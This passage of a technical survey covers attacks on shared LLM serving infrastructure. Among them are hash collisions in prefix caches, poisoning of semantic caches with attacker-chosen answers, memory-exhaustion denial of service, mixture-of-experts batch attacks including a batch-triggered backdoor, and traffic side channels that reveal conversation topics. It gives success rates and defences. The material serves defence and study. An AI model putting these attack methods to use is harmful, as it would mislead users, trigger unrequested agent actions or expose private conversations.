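The first of two low-overhead repairs is a secret random seed that the engine mixes into every hash. The attacker can then no longer search offline and has to send messages to the server and watch for cache hits. For the cache of 1.25 million blocks, Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that an attack would take hundreds of billions of messages and cost about $88 million. The operator has to distribute the secret seed to all machines that share a cache.

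The second repair is to use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. Finding any colliding pair would take about $2^{128}$ computations, and matching one particular prompt would take about $2^{255}$. SHA-256 takes ten times as long as Python's hash, so switching to it adds 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token. For the 100,000-token contract, that is 10 to 20 ms, while prefill takes well over a second.

vLLM first added a random seed and later SHA-256, but the paper describes both as options, so an operator still has to check which one an installation uses. AIBrix adopted a random seed. LMDeploy and rtp-llm had confirmed the problem by the time of publication, but the paper reports no fix from either.

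### Two images with the same bytes

Even a strong hash function can give different images the same cache key if it receives incomplete data. vLLM hashed images with BLAKE3, a cryptographic function, but passed it only the pixel values and not the dimensions. A 200×300 image and a 300×200 image both have 60,000 pixels, so they got the same key if their values were in the same order, even though the images looked different. Some image formats store a number for each pixel and a separate palette that assigns a colour to each number. vLLM left the palette out of the hash too, so two images could differ in all their colours and still have the same key.

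A service that screens uploads with a vision model could therefore apply to one image a verdict it had reached on another.

vLLM also ignored the dimensions of video and raw tensors, which caused the same kind of loss. Audio was safer, because vLLM normally loads it as a single list of numbers with no shape to lose. Text can lose information too, since some tokenizers replace every character they don't know with the same "unknown" token. In a prefix cache this does no harm by itself, because the model receives the same token IDs either way.

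SGLang had a different flaw in its handling of images. It hashed some of them with SHA-256 but kept only part of the hash as the key. A shorter key has fewer possible values, so collisions are easier to find.

*Canonical serialisation* fixes the missing metadata. The engine converts every image to one standard colour format and includes its dimensions in the data it hashes. vLLM has done this, and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM engine adopted the same scheme. SGLang's truncated hash needs a longer key instead.

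### Planting an answer in a semantic cache

A semantic cache accepts inexact matches by design, so an attacker doesn't need to break a hash function. Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, describe an attack that uses only ordinary requests:

1. The attacker sends a question that closely resembles a popular one, with extra text that steers the model towards an answer the attacker has chosen.
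2. The cache has no match, so the model answers. The cache stores the answer together with the embedding of the attacker's question.
3. Ben asks the popular question in his own words. His embedding is similar enough to the stored one, and the cache sends him the attacker's answer.

The cache sends Ben the false answer without running the model on his question. A model may ignore text that an attacker plants in a conversation or a retrieved document, but it has no chance to catch a false cached answer. That answer might promote an obscure brand to people who ask for the best VR headset, or tell parents that aspirin is safe for their child. Some agents also cache their actions, so a false entry could trigger the wrong tool.

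How often this works depends partly on the *similarity threshold*, the lowest score that counts as a match. GPTCache uses 0.8 by default. Suppose a support chatbot has cached only the answer to "How do I cancel my subscription?" and gets 1,000 questions in a day. The scores below are made up.

| New question | Similarity | Times asked | Is the cached answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I cancel my subscription? | 0.95 | 400 | Yes |
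| How do I cancel without losing my files? | 0.88 | 50 | No |
| How do I end my plan? | 0.83 | 250 | Yes |
| How do I pause my subscription? | 0.78 | 100 | No |
| How do I stop being charged? | 0.76 | 150 | Yes |
| How do I renew my subscription? | 0.72 | 50 | No |

With a threshold of 0.9, the cache answers 400 questions, all correctly. At 0.8 it answers 700, which saves the operator 300 more runs of the model, but 50 customers get the wrong answer. At 0.75 it answers 950, and 150 are wrong. No threshold accepts all the right matches and rejects all the wrong ones, because the question about losing files scores higher than two questions that the cached answer fits.

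An attacker aims for the same high similarity scores. The attack questions that Wu, Wang and colleagues wrote had an average similarity of 0.87 to their targets when the attacker knew nothing about the embedding model, and 0.94 when the attacker had a copy of it. Both averages would pass a threshold of 0.8.

### How well the attack works, and for how long

The researchers tried three ways of steering the model, with 500 attempts for each on every system. Averaged over the three, an attacker who didn't know the embedding model succeeded in 81% of attempts on AWS, 87% on Alibaba Cloud, 89% on Azure and 85% on GPTCache. Knowing the embedding model raised the GPTCache average to 90%. The researchers ran the cloud tests on applications they had deployed themselves, so the tests show how the caching features behave with default or recommended settings, and no real customer was affected.

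The attacker in these tests is an ordinary user of an application whose users all share one cache. Other users can get the false answer without typing the target question exactly. When a language model rephrased each of 20 target questions in 20 ways, 95.7% of the rephrased questions also returned the false answer.

Real customers may vary their wording more than a model does. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested GPTCache with 100 cancellation requests from a customer-support dataset, and on average 66% of them hit a planted entry. Raising the threshold above 0.75 sharply weakened this attack, but Wu, Wang and colleagues saw little change until 0.95 in their own test. The results probably differ because the second test measured answers to the exact question the attacker had targeted, and a higher threshold does more to protect people who phrase the question differently.

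Retrieval can make this attack easier. If an application adds retrieved documents to each question before checking the cache, different questions that retrieve the same documents look more alike. In the customer-support test, this raised the average similarity from about 0.77 to 0.83, and the attacker needed 100 planted entries instead of 500 for a comparable result. The documents did sometimes help the model resist the false message, and 8% of the hits no longer carried it.

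A planted entry expires quickly unless the attacker keeps resending it. Alibaba's cache deletes entries after 10 seconds by default, and the researchers used the same limit on AWS and Azure, which recommend an expiry time but don't set one. If customers ask the target question about once a minute, a 10-second entry has roughly a one-in-six chance of reaching anyone. Keeping it in the cache all day would take about 8,600 resends and cost around $0.90.

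GPTCache removes its oldest entry once it holds 1,000, so a planted entry lasts less time on a busier service. If 500 users together sent about two requests a second, the entry would last a little over eight minutes if every request missed the cache. It would last twice as long if half of them hit, because hits add no entries.

Genuine traffic also interferes with the attack. If someone has already asked a very similar question, the cache may answer the attacker's request from that entry without sending it to the model, or the genuine entry may score higher when the victim asks. In the tests, the result depended heavily on how similar the other entries were to the target and little on how many there were. The attack is therefore better suited to a new topic, such as breaking news, than to a question customers ask every few seconds.

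### Does similarity matching have to be insecure?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that the better a semantic cache is at recognising paraphrases, the easier it is to attack. A good cryptographic hash has an *avalanche effect*, where changing one character of the input changes the output completely. A semantic cache needs the opposite property, *locality*, because it can reuse an answer for a similar question only if the two questions get similar keys. They argue that locality conflicts with resistance to collisions.

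They support this with a lower bound on wrong matches. Let $h$ be the share of questions that hit a cached entry, and $r$ the share for which that entry's answer would be right. Then

$$\text{share of hits that are wrong} \ge 1 - \frac{r}{h}$$

In the subscription example, the cached answer is right for 800 of 1,000 questions, so $r = 0.8$. At a threshold of 0.75, $h$ is 0.95 and the bound is 15.8%, equal to the share of wrong hits in the table. At 0.8, $h$ is 0.7 and the bound is negative, so it is uninformative, although 7% of the hits are wrong. The bound shows that a cache makes mistakes if it answers more questions than it has right answers for, but it doesn't show that an attacker can choose those mistakes.

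For their experiments, Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a program that adds optimised text to an unrelated request until the request's embedding collides with that of a victim's question. They report a hit rate of 86% for hijacked replies and 90.6% for an agent's tool calls. Collisions found with one embedding model often worked on others. In a test with a financial agent, the attack caused an order the user hadn't asked for.

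However, a semantic cache can be safe without an avalanche effect, because a collision between two paraphrases is harmless. The cache needs to avoid matching questions that require different answers. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) call a hit *valid* if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question. They point out that an embedding compresses a text and may lose the detail that determines validity, in which case no rule that uses only the embeddings can recover it. But the cache also keeps the text of the old question and its answer, so a rule that used the text as well could check for that detail.

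They trained classifiers to separate valid hits from planted ones, allowing each to reject about 5% of valid hits. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of the two questions caught 61.5% of planted entries. Adding the embedding of the answer raised this to 76.3%. A classifier that used comparisons made after removing parts of the stored text caught 96.7%. So the conflict exists for a cache that decides by embeddings alone, but it doesn't rule out reusing answers for questions with similar meanings.

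This paper also found that many cache hits were invalid even without an attacker. At a threshold of 0.90, only 15.8% of hits were valid on prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, while the rates were 14.2% for a set of search queries and 53.3% for classification tasks. LMArena prompts are unusually varied, so a chatbot with a narrow subject would probably do better. But these rates are low enough that an operator should measure accuracy on its own traffic before worrying about poisoning.

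### Checking a match before sending the answer

Filters that inspect each incoming question work poorly, because the attacker's question can look perfectly normal. The three types of filter that Wu, Wang and colleagues tried had average F1 scores between 0.37 and 0.53. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect.)

They propose checking the new question against the cached answer instead. A small language model measures how surprising the answer is as a reply to that question, and the cache rejects the answer if it is too surprising. The check scored 0.87 against the simplest form of the attack when the attacker didn't know the embedding model, and between 0.80 and 0.92 across all the forms they tested.

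A false alarm does little harm, since the service just runs the model as if the cache had missed. Missed attacks matter more, and the detector missed 16% of attacks in the 0.87 case. If an attacker tried ten entries and each had an independent 16% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. The detector is also weaker on open-ended questions. An advertisement for an obscure headset is a natural reply to "What is the best VR device today?", so the detector may not flag it as surprising.

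In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a small model write the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and compare them with the start of the cached one. They report that almost no attacks got through and that the cache kept over 90% of its legitimate hits. They also prove that the check will probably catch any attack if the false answer differs substantially in meaning from the true one and the difference shows in the first few tokens.

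A short factual error can break the first assumption, because an answer that names the wrong mountain may be worded almost identically to the right one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested this defence and several others, setting each to reject about 5% of legitimate hits. Their own defence deletes parts of the stored question and measures the similarity again. If the rest matches the new question better than the whole did, the deleted part was probably there to steer the model. They also check for signs that the deleted part influenced the answer, so that harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" don't trigger a rejection.

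| Defence | Optimised strings caught | Appended false answers caught | Fluently disguised false answers caught | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | None |
| Secret text added before embedding | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% | None |
| LaCache | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 108.5 ms |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 4.4 s |
| Deletion test | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 0.02 ms |

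Zhang, Liu and colleagues built their case on the kind of attack in the first column, which is the easiest to stop. Attacks written in plain language are harder to detect than those using optimised strings. The deletion test appears to work best, but its inventors ran the comparison and designed the disguised attack in the third column. An attacker who knew the victim's exact question and optimised against the test still succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% without the test.

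It also does little to stop wrong hits that no attacker caused. On the LMArena prompts, it rejected 30.6% of all hits and 5.3% of the valid ones, which would leave a cache where only about 22% of hits are valid.

### What separate namespaces can fix

The prefix and image collisions are ordinary bugs that can be patched. An engine with a full-length cryptographic hash and complete serialisation can keep sharing blocks. In an unpatched engine, separate namespaces limit the damage because an attacker in one namespace can't plant entries in another. A secret cache salt, which operators already use against timing attacks, provides this separation. But an automated code reviewer or image filter handles every submission under its own account, so the attacker's two inputs share a namespace, and only fixing the cache key prevents them from colliding.

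Giving each user a separate namespace in a semantic cache stops users from poisoning each other's answers. It also removes most of the cache's benefit because, as Wu, Wang and colleagues note, one person rarely asks the same thing twice. A namespace for each company keeps the savings, but an attacker can sign up as one of the company's customers and poison the other customers' answers.

Alibaba responded by agreeing to add a warning to its documentation, and AWS and Azure were still investigating when the paper came out. GPTCache accepted an optional filter in which a language model reviews each match. The filter cut the average rate of poisoned hits from 66% to 27% in Wu, Ying and colleagues' test, but it adds 0.2 to 3 seconds to a reply.

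No patch can remove the weakness entirely while the cache accepts inexact matches and any user can add entries. An operator can restrict who adds entries, for example by allowing only reviewed answers into the shared cache and sending all other questions to the model. This suits a support chatbot with a few hundred common questions. A general assistant gets too many different questions for anyone to review the answers, and is probably safer with only a prefix cache.

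## Batching and scheduling: exhausting or influencing a shared server

A customer with a separate cache salt can't test for other customers' cached text or plant false blocks in their prompts, but still shares an accelerator with them. That customer's requests use memory and computing time that the other customers' requests need. In some models, that customer's requests can also change the numbers the model computes for the others.

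### How a full server makes people wait

The token budget limits the computation in each step and resets at the next step. A running request, however, keeps its KV-cache memory blocks until it finishes, and it needs another block for every 16 tokens it adds.

Suppose an engine has 40 GiB for the KV cache and the model needs 128 KiB per token, as Llama-3.1-8B does:

$$\frac{40 \times 2^{30}}{128 \times 2^{10}} = 327{,}680 \text{ tokens}$$

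This is enough for ten requests of 32,768 tokens or about 327 chats of 1,000 tokens. With short chats, the engine may first reach its limit on requests per step. Sun and Xiao found that vLLM's default limit is 256 on an Nvidia L40S.

A limit on requests per minute counts a chat and a very long request equally. If each token of a reply takes 50 ms, a chat with a 700-token prompt and a 300-token reply occupies an average of 850 tokens of cache for 15 seconds. A request with a 24,768-token prompt and an 8,000-token reply occupies an average of 28,768 tokens for 400 seconds. Measured as memory multiplied by time, the long request uses about 900 times as much as the chat. If every customer may send ten requests a minute, one customer can fill the whole cache with long requests without exceeding the limit, while another who sends ten chats a minute uses 3% of it.

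The scheduler determines what happens when memory runs short. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheduler in vLLM 0.11.2, which admits waiting requests in order of arrival. If the request at the front needs more memory than is free, the scheduler admits no more requests until it fits. Suppose there is space for 12,000 tokens and the request at the front needs 20,000. Ten chats of 1,000 tokens behind it would fit, but they must wait until running requests release enough memory for the large one. This is called *head-of-line blocking*. The rule is meant to be fair, since without it a steady supply of small requests could keep a large one waiting forever.

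Running requests also grow, and together they may need more blocks than the engine has. vLLM then *preempts* the request it admitted most recently, taking away its blocks and putting the request back at the front of the queue. Older versions could copy the blocks to host memory, but current ones discard them and later recompute them from the prompt and everything the model had written so far. For a request that had reached 30,000 tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes at least half a second on an H100 at its peak rate, unless the prefix cache still holds some of the blocks. When no blocks are free, another request in the batch can trigger the preemption by needing just one more block of 16 tokens.

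When SGLang admits a request, it reserves memory for the longest reply the request allows, up to 4,096 tokens. In the 40 GiB example, 80 requests that allow replies of that length would reserve the entire cache, even if every reply turned out to be one sentence. SGLang would then admit no more requests, although much of its memory was empty.

An attacker can use these rules to delay other users with nothing but well-formed requests.

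### Making the model write for too long

Most research on denial of service against language models has looked for inputs that make the model generate as much text as possible, by trapping it in repetition or provoking needless reasoning. The operator pays for a lot of unwanted computation, but other users don't necessarily notice.

Wang and colleagues tested this on vLLM with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one L40S GPU. They used LoopLLM, a published attack that causes repetitive output, and ran batches of 16 requests. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests were malicious, the time to first token for ordinary users rose by only 3% to 5.7%, and the gap between tokens grew by about 5 ms, or 7%.

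Continuous batching explains the small effect. An endless reply occupies one of the 16 batch slots, but the other 15 still free up as normal replies finish, so the extra wait doesn't depend on how long the malicious reply runs. The gaps between tokens do grow, because the engine reads more KV cache at every step.

This protection lasts only while there is free memory. In the paper's main tests, the attacks sometimes filled the cache, and other users then waited much longer. ExtendAttack, which provokes long reasoning, raised the average TTFT from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and cost the attacker $0.85. So the paper's claim that such attacks are "largely ineffective" is broader than its results support.

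### Keeping the memory full

Wang and colleagues propose an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that targets the memory limit directly. The attacker first triggers long replies, which fill the cache until new requests have to wait. Smaller requests then keep the cache at its limit, so the engine repeatedly preempts other users' requests and recomputes their work. The attacker can't see how full the cache is but can estimate it, because the gaps between tokens in their own replies lengthen as it fills.

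The table shows the average TTFT for ordinary users on vLLM and the attacker's cost, assuming prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens.

| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack alone | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s ($0.92) | 11.05 s ($0.75) | 35.95 s ($0.42) |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s ($0.68) | 97.83 s ($0.67) | 104.50 s ($0.46) |
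| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s ($0.85) | 5.31 s ($0.95) | 16.08 s ($0.86) |

The delays are very uneven. In the Qwen test with ordinary prompts, the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more. These requests account for at least 4 seconds of the 11-second average. Some users would have given up long before getting an answer, while many others may have noticed little delay.

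The timing of an attacker's requests matters more on some systems than on others. On the DeepSeek model, Fill and Squeeze with ordinary prompts did less damage than ExtendAttack alone and cost more. On SGLang, LoopLLM delayed Gemma users by an average of 267 seconds for $0.99, while Fill and Squeeze delayed them by 212 seconds for $0.86. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SGLang's advance reservations, which let an attacker use up the server's capacity quickly by simply flooding it.

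A few dollars' worth of requests can therefore make a single-GPU server nearly unusable. This is much weaker evidence of a risk to large commercial services. When the researchers spread the model over eight GPUs and kept the attack at the same strength, the extra memory neutralised it. An attacker targeting a service with hundreds of engines would have to fill each one they wanted to slow down. In a replay of real traffic patterns, however, the attack cost 40% less at peak load because other users had already taken much of the memory.

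Estimating how full the cache is also gets harder outside the laboratory. On the test server, the estimator chose the correct level out of ten 87% of the time. An industry partner let the researchers test it on a production service running a 235-billion-parameter model, without attacking anything. Accuracy was 77% with one copy of the model. It fell to 68% when requests alternated between two copies and the researchers didn't retrain the estimator.

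### Pushing other customers' prefixes out of the cache

An attacker can also slow down a customer who depends on the prefix cache. Because vLLM overwrites the oldest unused blocks first, a flood of new prompts eventually replaces everyone else's stored prefixes. The customer's next request still gets a correct answer, but the server has to repeat the whole prefill.

obormot, whose timing test showed that one request can confirm a cached prompt, tried this in a later post on the blog brain overflow (2026). The victim repeatedly sent a prompt of about 619 tokens to vLLM 0.19.1, which ran a 3-billion-parameter model on one RTX 3090. A flood of 423 requests in a minute raised the victim's TTFT from 73 ms to as much as 701 ms.

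Eviction seems to explain little of the slowdown, although the post attributes most of it to eviction. The victim's first request after the flood stopped still missed the cache but took only 113 ms. Losing the cached prefix therefore added about 40 ms, and most of the other 588 ms presumably came from competing with the flood for the GPU. Eviction would matter more with a longer prefix, such as the 100,000-token contract, which would take seconds to prefill again.

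A prefix in constant use is hard to evict, because every use makes it the most recent entry again. Suppose the victim sends a prefix every ten seconds to the engine with 40 GiB of cache. To evict it, the attacker would have to write up to 327,680 new tokens between uses, or nearly 33,000 a second. An H100 at its theoretical peak can prefill about 62,000 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model, so the attack would take more than half of the chip's capacity. Its main effect would then be to slow other users down by keeping the GPU busy.

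Giving each tenant a separate cache key doesn't stop the flood, although the same post suggests it would because tenants would no longer share entries. In *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches*, Wang and Buyya (2026) tested tenants with separate namespaces in vLLM 0.10.2. All the tenants' blocks still came from one pool of memory, so the engine could evict the victim's blocks to make room for the attacker's text. Under a flood of prompts that were each sent only once, only 5.5% of the victim's prompt text was in the cache when the victim needed it.

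Those tests used a deliberately tiny cache of 511 blocks, of which the victim's prefixes needed 384. A milder test spread the flood over a longer time, and the victim still found 92.6% of its text in the cache, compared with 99.2% without an attack.

Wang and Buyya's defence, PrefixShield, makes each tenant answerable for the new blocks it creates. Every tenant has a balance that refills at a fixed rate $\rho$ up to a maximum $\beta$. If a request creates $n$ new blocks, the balance becomes

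$$B(t) = \min\{\beta,\ B(t_0) + \rho\,(t - t_0)\} - n$$

where $t_0$ is the time of the last update. Reusing a cached block costs nothing. When the engine needs memory, it takes blocks from the tenant with the largest debt, adjusted for the rate each tenant has paid for. With the paper's standard settings of 40 blocks per second and a maximum of 192, a new 16,000-token prompt creates 1,000 blocks and leaves a tenant with a full balance 808 blocks in debt. The debt takes about 20 seconds to clear. In the meantime, the tenant can still use any memory that is free.

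With a cache of 4,096 blocks, PrefixShield raised the victim's hit rate during a flood from 4.9% to 84.9%. In the tiny cache, it raised the rate only to 14.9%, and the slowest 5% of replies took almost exactly as long as before. It had no effect on an attacker who created blocks more slowly than the balance refilled. An honest customer who uploads many long documents goes into debt just as an attacker does, and may therefore lose cached text.

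The attacker's cost depends on how the provider charges. obormot points out that Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price for text written to its cache and a tenth of the normal price for text read from it. The attacker therefore pays extra for every token of the flood, while a victim who misses the cache pays about ten times as much for that part of the prompt. obormot expects an attacker on such a service to run into rate limits before the flood does much damage.

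### When other people's requests change an answer

The attacks so far only delay replies. In most models, attention masks keep the requests in a batch from affecting each other's content, but some *mixture-of-experts* models connect the requests in another way. Certain layers in these models contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. This saves computation because each token uses only part of the model.

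If many tokens in a batch go to the same expert, that expert becomes a bottleneck. Some designs therefore cap the number of tokens each one accepts:

$$\text{capacity} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,N}{n}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $n$ the number of experts, $k$ the number of experts chosen per token, and $C$ a factor that leaves some slack. A token that arrives after its expert is full skips that expert. The token's result therefore depends on the other tokens in the batch, including those from other customers.

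*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed that an attacker could use this to change someone else's answer. The researchers asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, to complete "1+1=". The batch held 96 tokens, and each token could use two experts. With $C$ at 1.6, each expert could accept at most 38 tokens. The researchers filled the rest of the batch with text chosen to fill the experts that the question needed, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

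The demonstration depended on conditions the researchers created. They controlled every other request in the batch and put the victim's last. They also added the cap on tokens per expert, because Mixtral doesn't have one, and the attack failed on the unmodified model. It also failed when each expert could accept half the tokens in the batch, or when the victim's request came first.

In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used the same connection to read a prompt. Their model used *expert-choice routing*, in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens, up to its capacity. Suppose a token from the victim's prompt and one from the attacker's guess compete for an expert's last place. If the guess is right, both tokens have the same score, and their order in the batch determines which one gets in. The attacker can therefore test a guess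 by sending the batch twice, with the order reversed the second time, and checking whether their own output changes.

"Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts" describes an attack that recovers another user's text from a shared batch. It recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words completely, using about 100 queries per letter on average. The attacker needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and the victim's text in every batch. The experiment used only the first two layers of Mixtral with a replaced router, rounded the router's weights to produce ties, and limited the guesses to 27 characters.

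Current language-model services mostly don't meet these conditions. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the model, a large mixture-of-experts model from 2024, drops no tokens during inference, and vLLM's standard code for such models processes every token that the router assigns to an expert. Expert-choice routing also suits text generation poorly, because whether an expert accepts a token can depend on later tokens that the model hasn't generated yet. An operator who caps the number of tokens per expert to save computation would bring the risk back. Hayes and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of each batch and giving experts more spare capacity, which stopped their attack but doesn't guarantee protection.

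Caps on the number of tokens each expert processes are still common in image models. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) describes an attack in which the publisher of such a model hides a malicious behaviour in it and trains one expert to suppress that behaviour. The model behaves normally in the small batches typical of an audit. In a large batch, the suppressing expert can reach its cap, and tokens that skip it trigger the behaviour.

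### Rounding errors that depend on the batch

Even in a model without experts, the output can depend on how busy the server is. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

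GPU programs, or *kernels*, often split a long sum differently for different batch sizes because this is faster. Other customers' traffic changes the batch size, so it can also change the last digits of a calculation. This usually doesn't change the text, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that may differ.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It sent the same prompt to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different replies. It then wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a test on a smaller model, an improved version of these kernels took 42 seconds to finish a job that took 26 seconds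 with vLLM's normal kernels.

This would be hard to use as an attack, because someone who sends extra traffic can change the size of a victim's batch but has no obvious way to choose the resulting error. It matters more to people who need to check a reply by rerunning the prompt, since a different answer doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the first.

### Limiting what one customer can take

Commercial services already limit tokens per minute, but this doesn't account for how long the tokens stay in memory. Capping the KV cache that each customer can hold at once protects the memory more directly.

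Choosing the size of such a quota is difficult. If the engine with 40 GiB serves 100 customers and guarantees each an equal share, nobody can hold more than 3,276 tokens, and the 100,000-token contract can't run at all. If each customer may hold 32,768 tokens, ten customers can fill the engine, and so can one attacker with ten accounts. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend applying the quota to the person or company behind the accounts. The provider must then know who its customers are, and a relay with thousands of anonymous users may not know this.

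An output cap limits how far each request can grow. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fill and Squeeze caused 27 preemptions but didn't increase the average TTFT, and the attacker spent $3.73. The researchers attribute the unchanged TTFT to an 8,192-token limit on the whole context and the model's tendency to finish early. The limit presumably came from the server's settings, because Llama 3.1 supports 128K tokens. The DeepSeek model that the attack did slow down has the same architecture. Such a low context limit would also prevent customers from asking about long contracts or large codebases.

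A scheduler can remove head-of-line blocking by skipping a request that doesn't fit and admitting smaller ones behind it, but a steady stream of short chats might then keep the large request waiting indefinitely. A fair scheduler records how many tokens it has processed for each customer and serves the one with the lowest total next. Someone who floods the queue then mostly delays their own requests, unless they spread those requests over many accounts. Neither method takes memory away from running requests, so other users' replies could still slow down while the cache is full.

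The engine could also preempt the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one. An attacker's long replies would then be the most likely to be preempted, but so would honest users' requests with long documents, which take the most computation to redo. Wang and colleagues discuss these scheduling changes but don't measure any of them, so there is no good estimate of how much they would degrade performance in normal use.

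Admission control at the gateway can refuse new requests once the queue is too long. Accepted requests are then answered in reasonable time, but during an attack some honest customers get an error message. The gateway also has to estimate how long each reply will be. If it assumes that each reply will reach its maximum length, as SGLang does up to 4,096 tokens, it refuses requests while memory is still free.

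Reserving capacity protects a customer most reliably, because other tenants can't fill the reserved memory, but it also wastes the most capacity. Wang and Buyya split a cache into two fixed halves and left one tenant idle. The active tenant found 18% of its text in its own half, compared with 99% when it could use the whole cache, and the slowest 5% of its replies took at least 277 ms to start instead of 38 ms. A fixed share can also be too small for the customer's needs. In the slow flood, the victim's prefixes needed 384 blocks but its half had only 255, so it found none of its text in the cache, compared with 92.6% without a partition.

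## Speculative decoding and streaming: what the pace of a reply reveals

Reserved capacity keeps other tenants from slowing a customer's replies, but many engines still produce predictable text faster than unusual text. Anyone who can watch the customer's network connection can see the difference in speed.

### Draft, check, accept or reject

Decode spends most of its time reading the model's weights. Batching shares each reading among many users, and *speculative decoding* shares it among several tokens of one reply:

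1. A cheap method, often a much smaller model, drafts the next few tokens.
2. The main model processes the whole draft in one pass.
3. The engine accepts the drafted tokens up to the first one that the main model rejects.
4. It replaces the rejected token with one from the main model, discards the rest of the draft and starts again. If the main model accepts the whole draft, the same pass supplies one extra token.

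Because replies usually involve random sampling, the engine needs a rule for rejecting tokens. If the drafting model gave token $x$ probability $q(x)$ and the main model gives it $p(x)$, the engine accepts $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. After a rejection it draws a replacement, the *recovered token*, with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$. Together these give

$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0,\ p(x)-q(x)) = p(x)$$

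so each token appears exactly as often as it would without drafting. Only the speed changes.

Suppose every word and full stop is one token, and the engine drafts three tokens at a time. "This agreement is governed by English law." is standard wording, so the main model accepts every draft and the sentence arrives in two bursts of four tokens. "The tenant shall feed my elderly llamas." also has eight tokens, but takes six passes:

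| Pass | Draft | Sent to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tenant must | The tenant shall |
| 2 | pay the rent | feed |
| 3 | the landlord's dog | my |
| 4 | dog every day | elderly |
| 5 | mother every day | llamas |
| 6 | . The landlord | . |

If each drafted token has the same independent chance $\alpha$ of acceptance and the engine drafts $k$ tokens, a pass produces on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

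tokens. With three drafted tokens, that is 3.4 per pass when $\alpha$ is 0.9 and 1.4 when it is 0.3. A 300-token reply then takes about 87 passes in the first case and 212 in the second.

### What encryption leaves visible

Connections to LLM services normally use TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. TLS hides the text but not its approximate length, because the ciphers in common use add only a constant number of bytes to each message. An eavesdropper can therefore estimate the length of a reply sent all at once. When a service streams its reply, it sends a message for every token or burst of tokens, and the eavesdropper can see the size and timing of each message.

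A network observer, such as an internet provider or a compromised router, can record both. Another API customer might be able to time a shared cache but normally can't record either, because the victim's packets don't pass through that customer's network.

### Recognising questions and topics

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) inferred the topic of a conversation from the gaps between packets. They tested five open-source methods of speeding up generation, using a simple Gaussian mixture model to tell requests for medical advice from requests for coding help. After several exchanges, the model was right 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the method. On the ChatGPT website, a small neural network that also used packet sizes was right 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, where guessing would give 50%. It identified which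 of ten languages a reply was in about half the time.

Such classifiers can go out of date. When Carlini and Nasr repeated a simpler test over a month, the attack's accuracy on GPT-3.5 suddenly fell to chance, while the attacks on two Claude models still worked. OpenAI had presumably changed how it served GPT-3.5.

Packet sizes are a steadier signal than timing, because a busy network changes when packets arrive but not how big they are. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 3 8B with speculative decoding on a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user. They used a random forest classifier to identify which of 50 medical questions the user had asked. With fairly predictable sampling, it was right 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% from timing, compared with 2% for guessing. With more random sampling, accuracy from packet sizes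 fell to 24%.

The attacker had already recorded the traffic for those same 50 questions. In local tests of three other drafting methods, rewording the questions cut the best accuracy to between 19% and 40%. These lower figures better reflect the risk, because a real patient's wording would rarely match the recorded questions.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether they could detect one sensitive topic in traffic from commercial services. They sent 28 hosted models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, each up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained boosted decision trees, a recurrent neural network and a small Transformer to recognize the topic from packet sizes and timing. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct,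 averaged over stricter and looser settings. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models, and 71.2% on the most resistant one, Amazon's Nova Lite.

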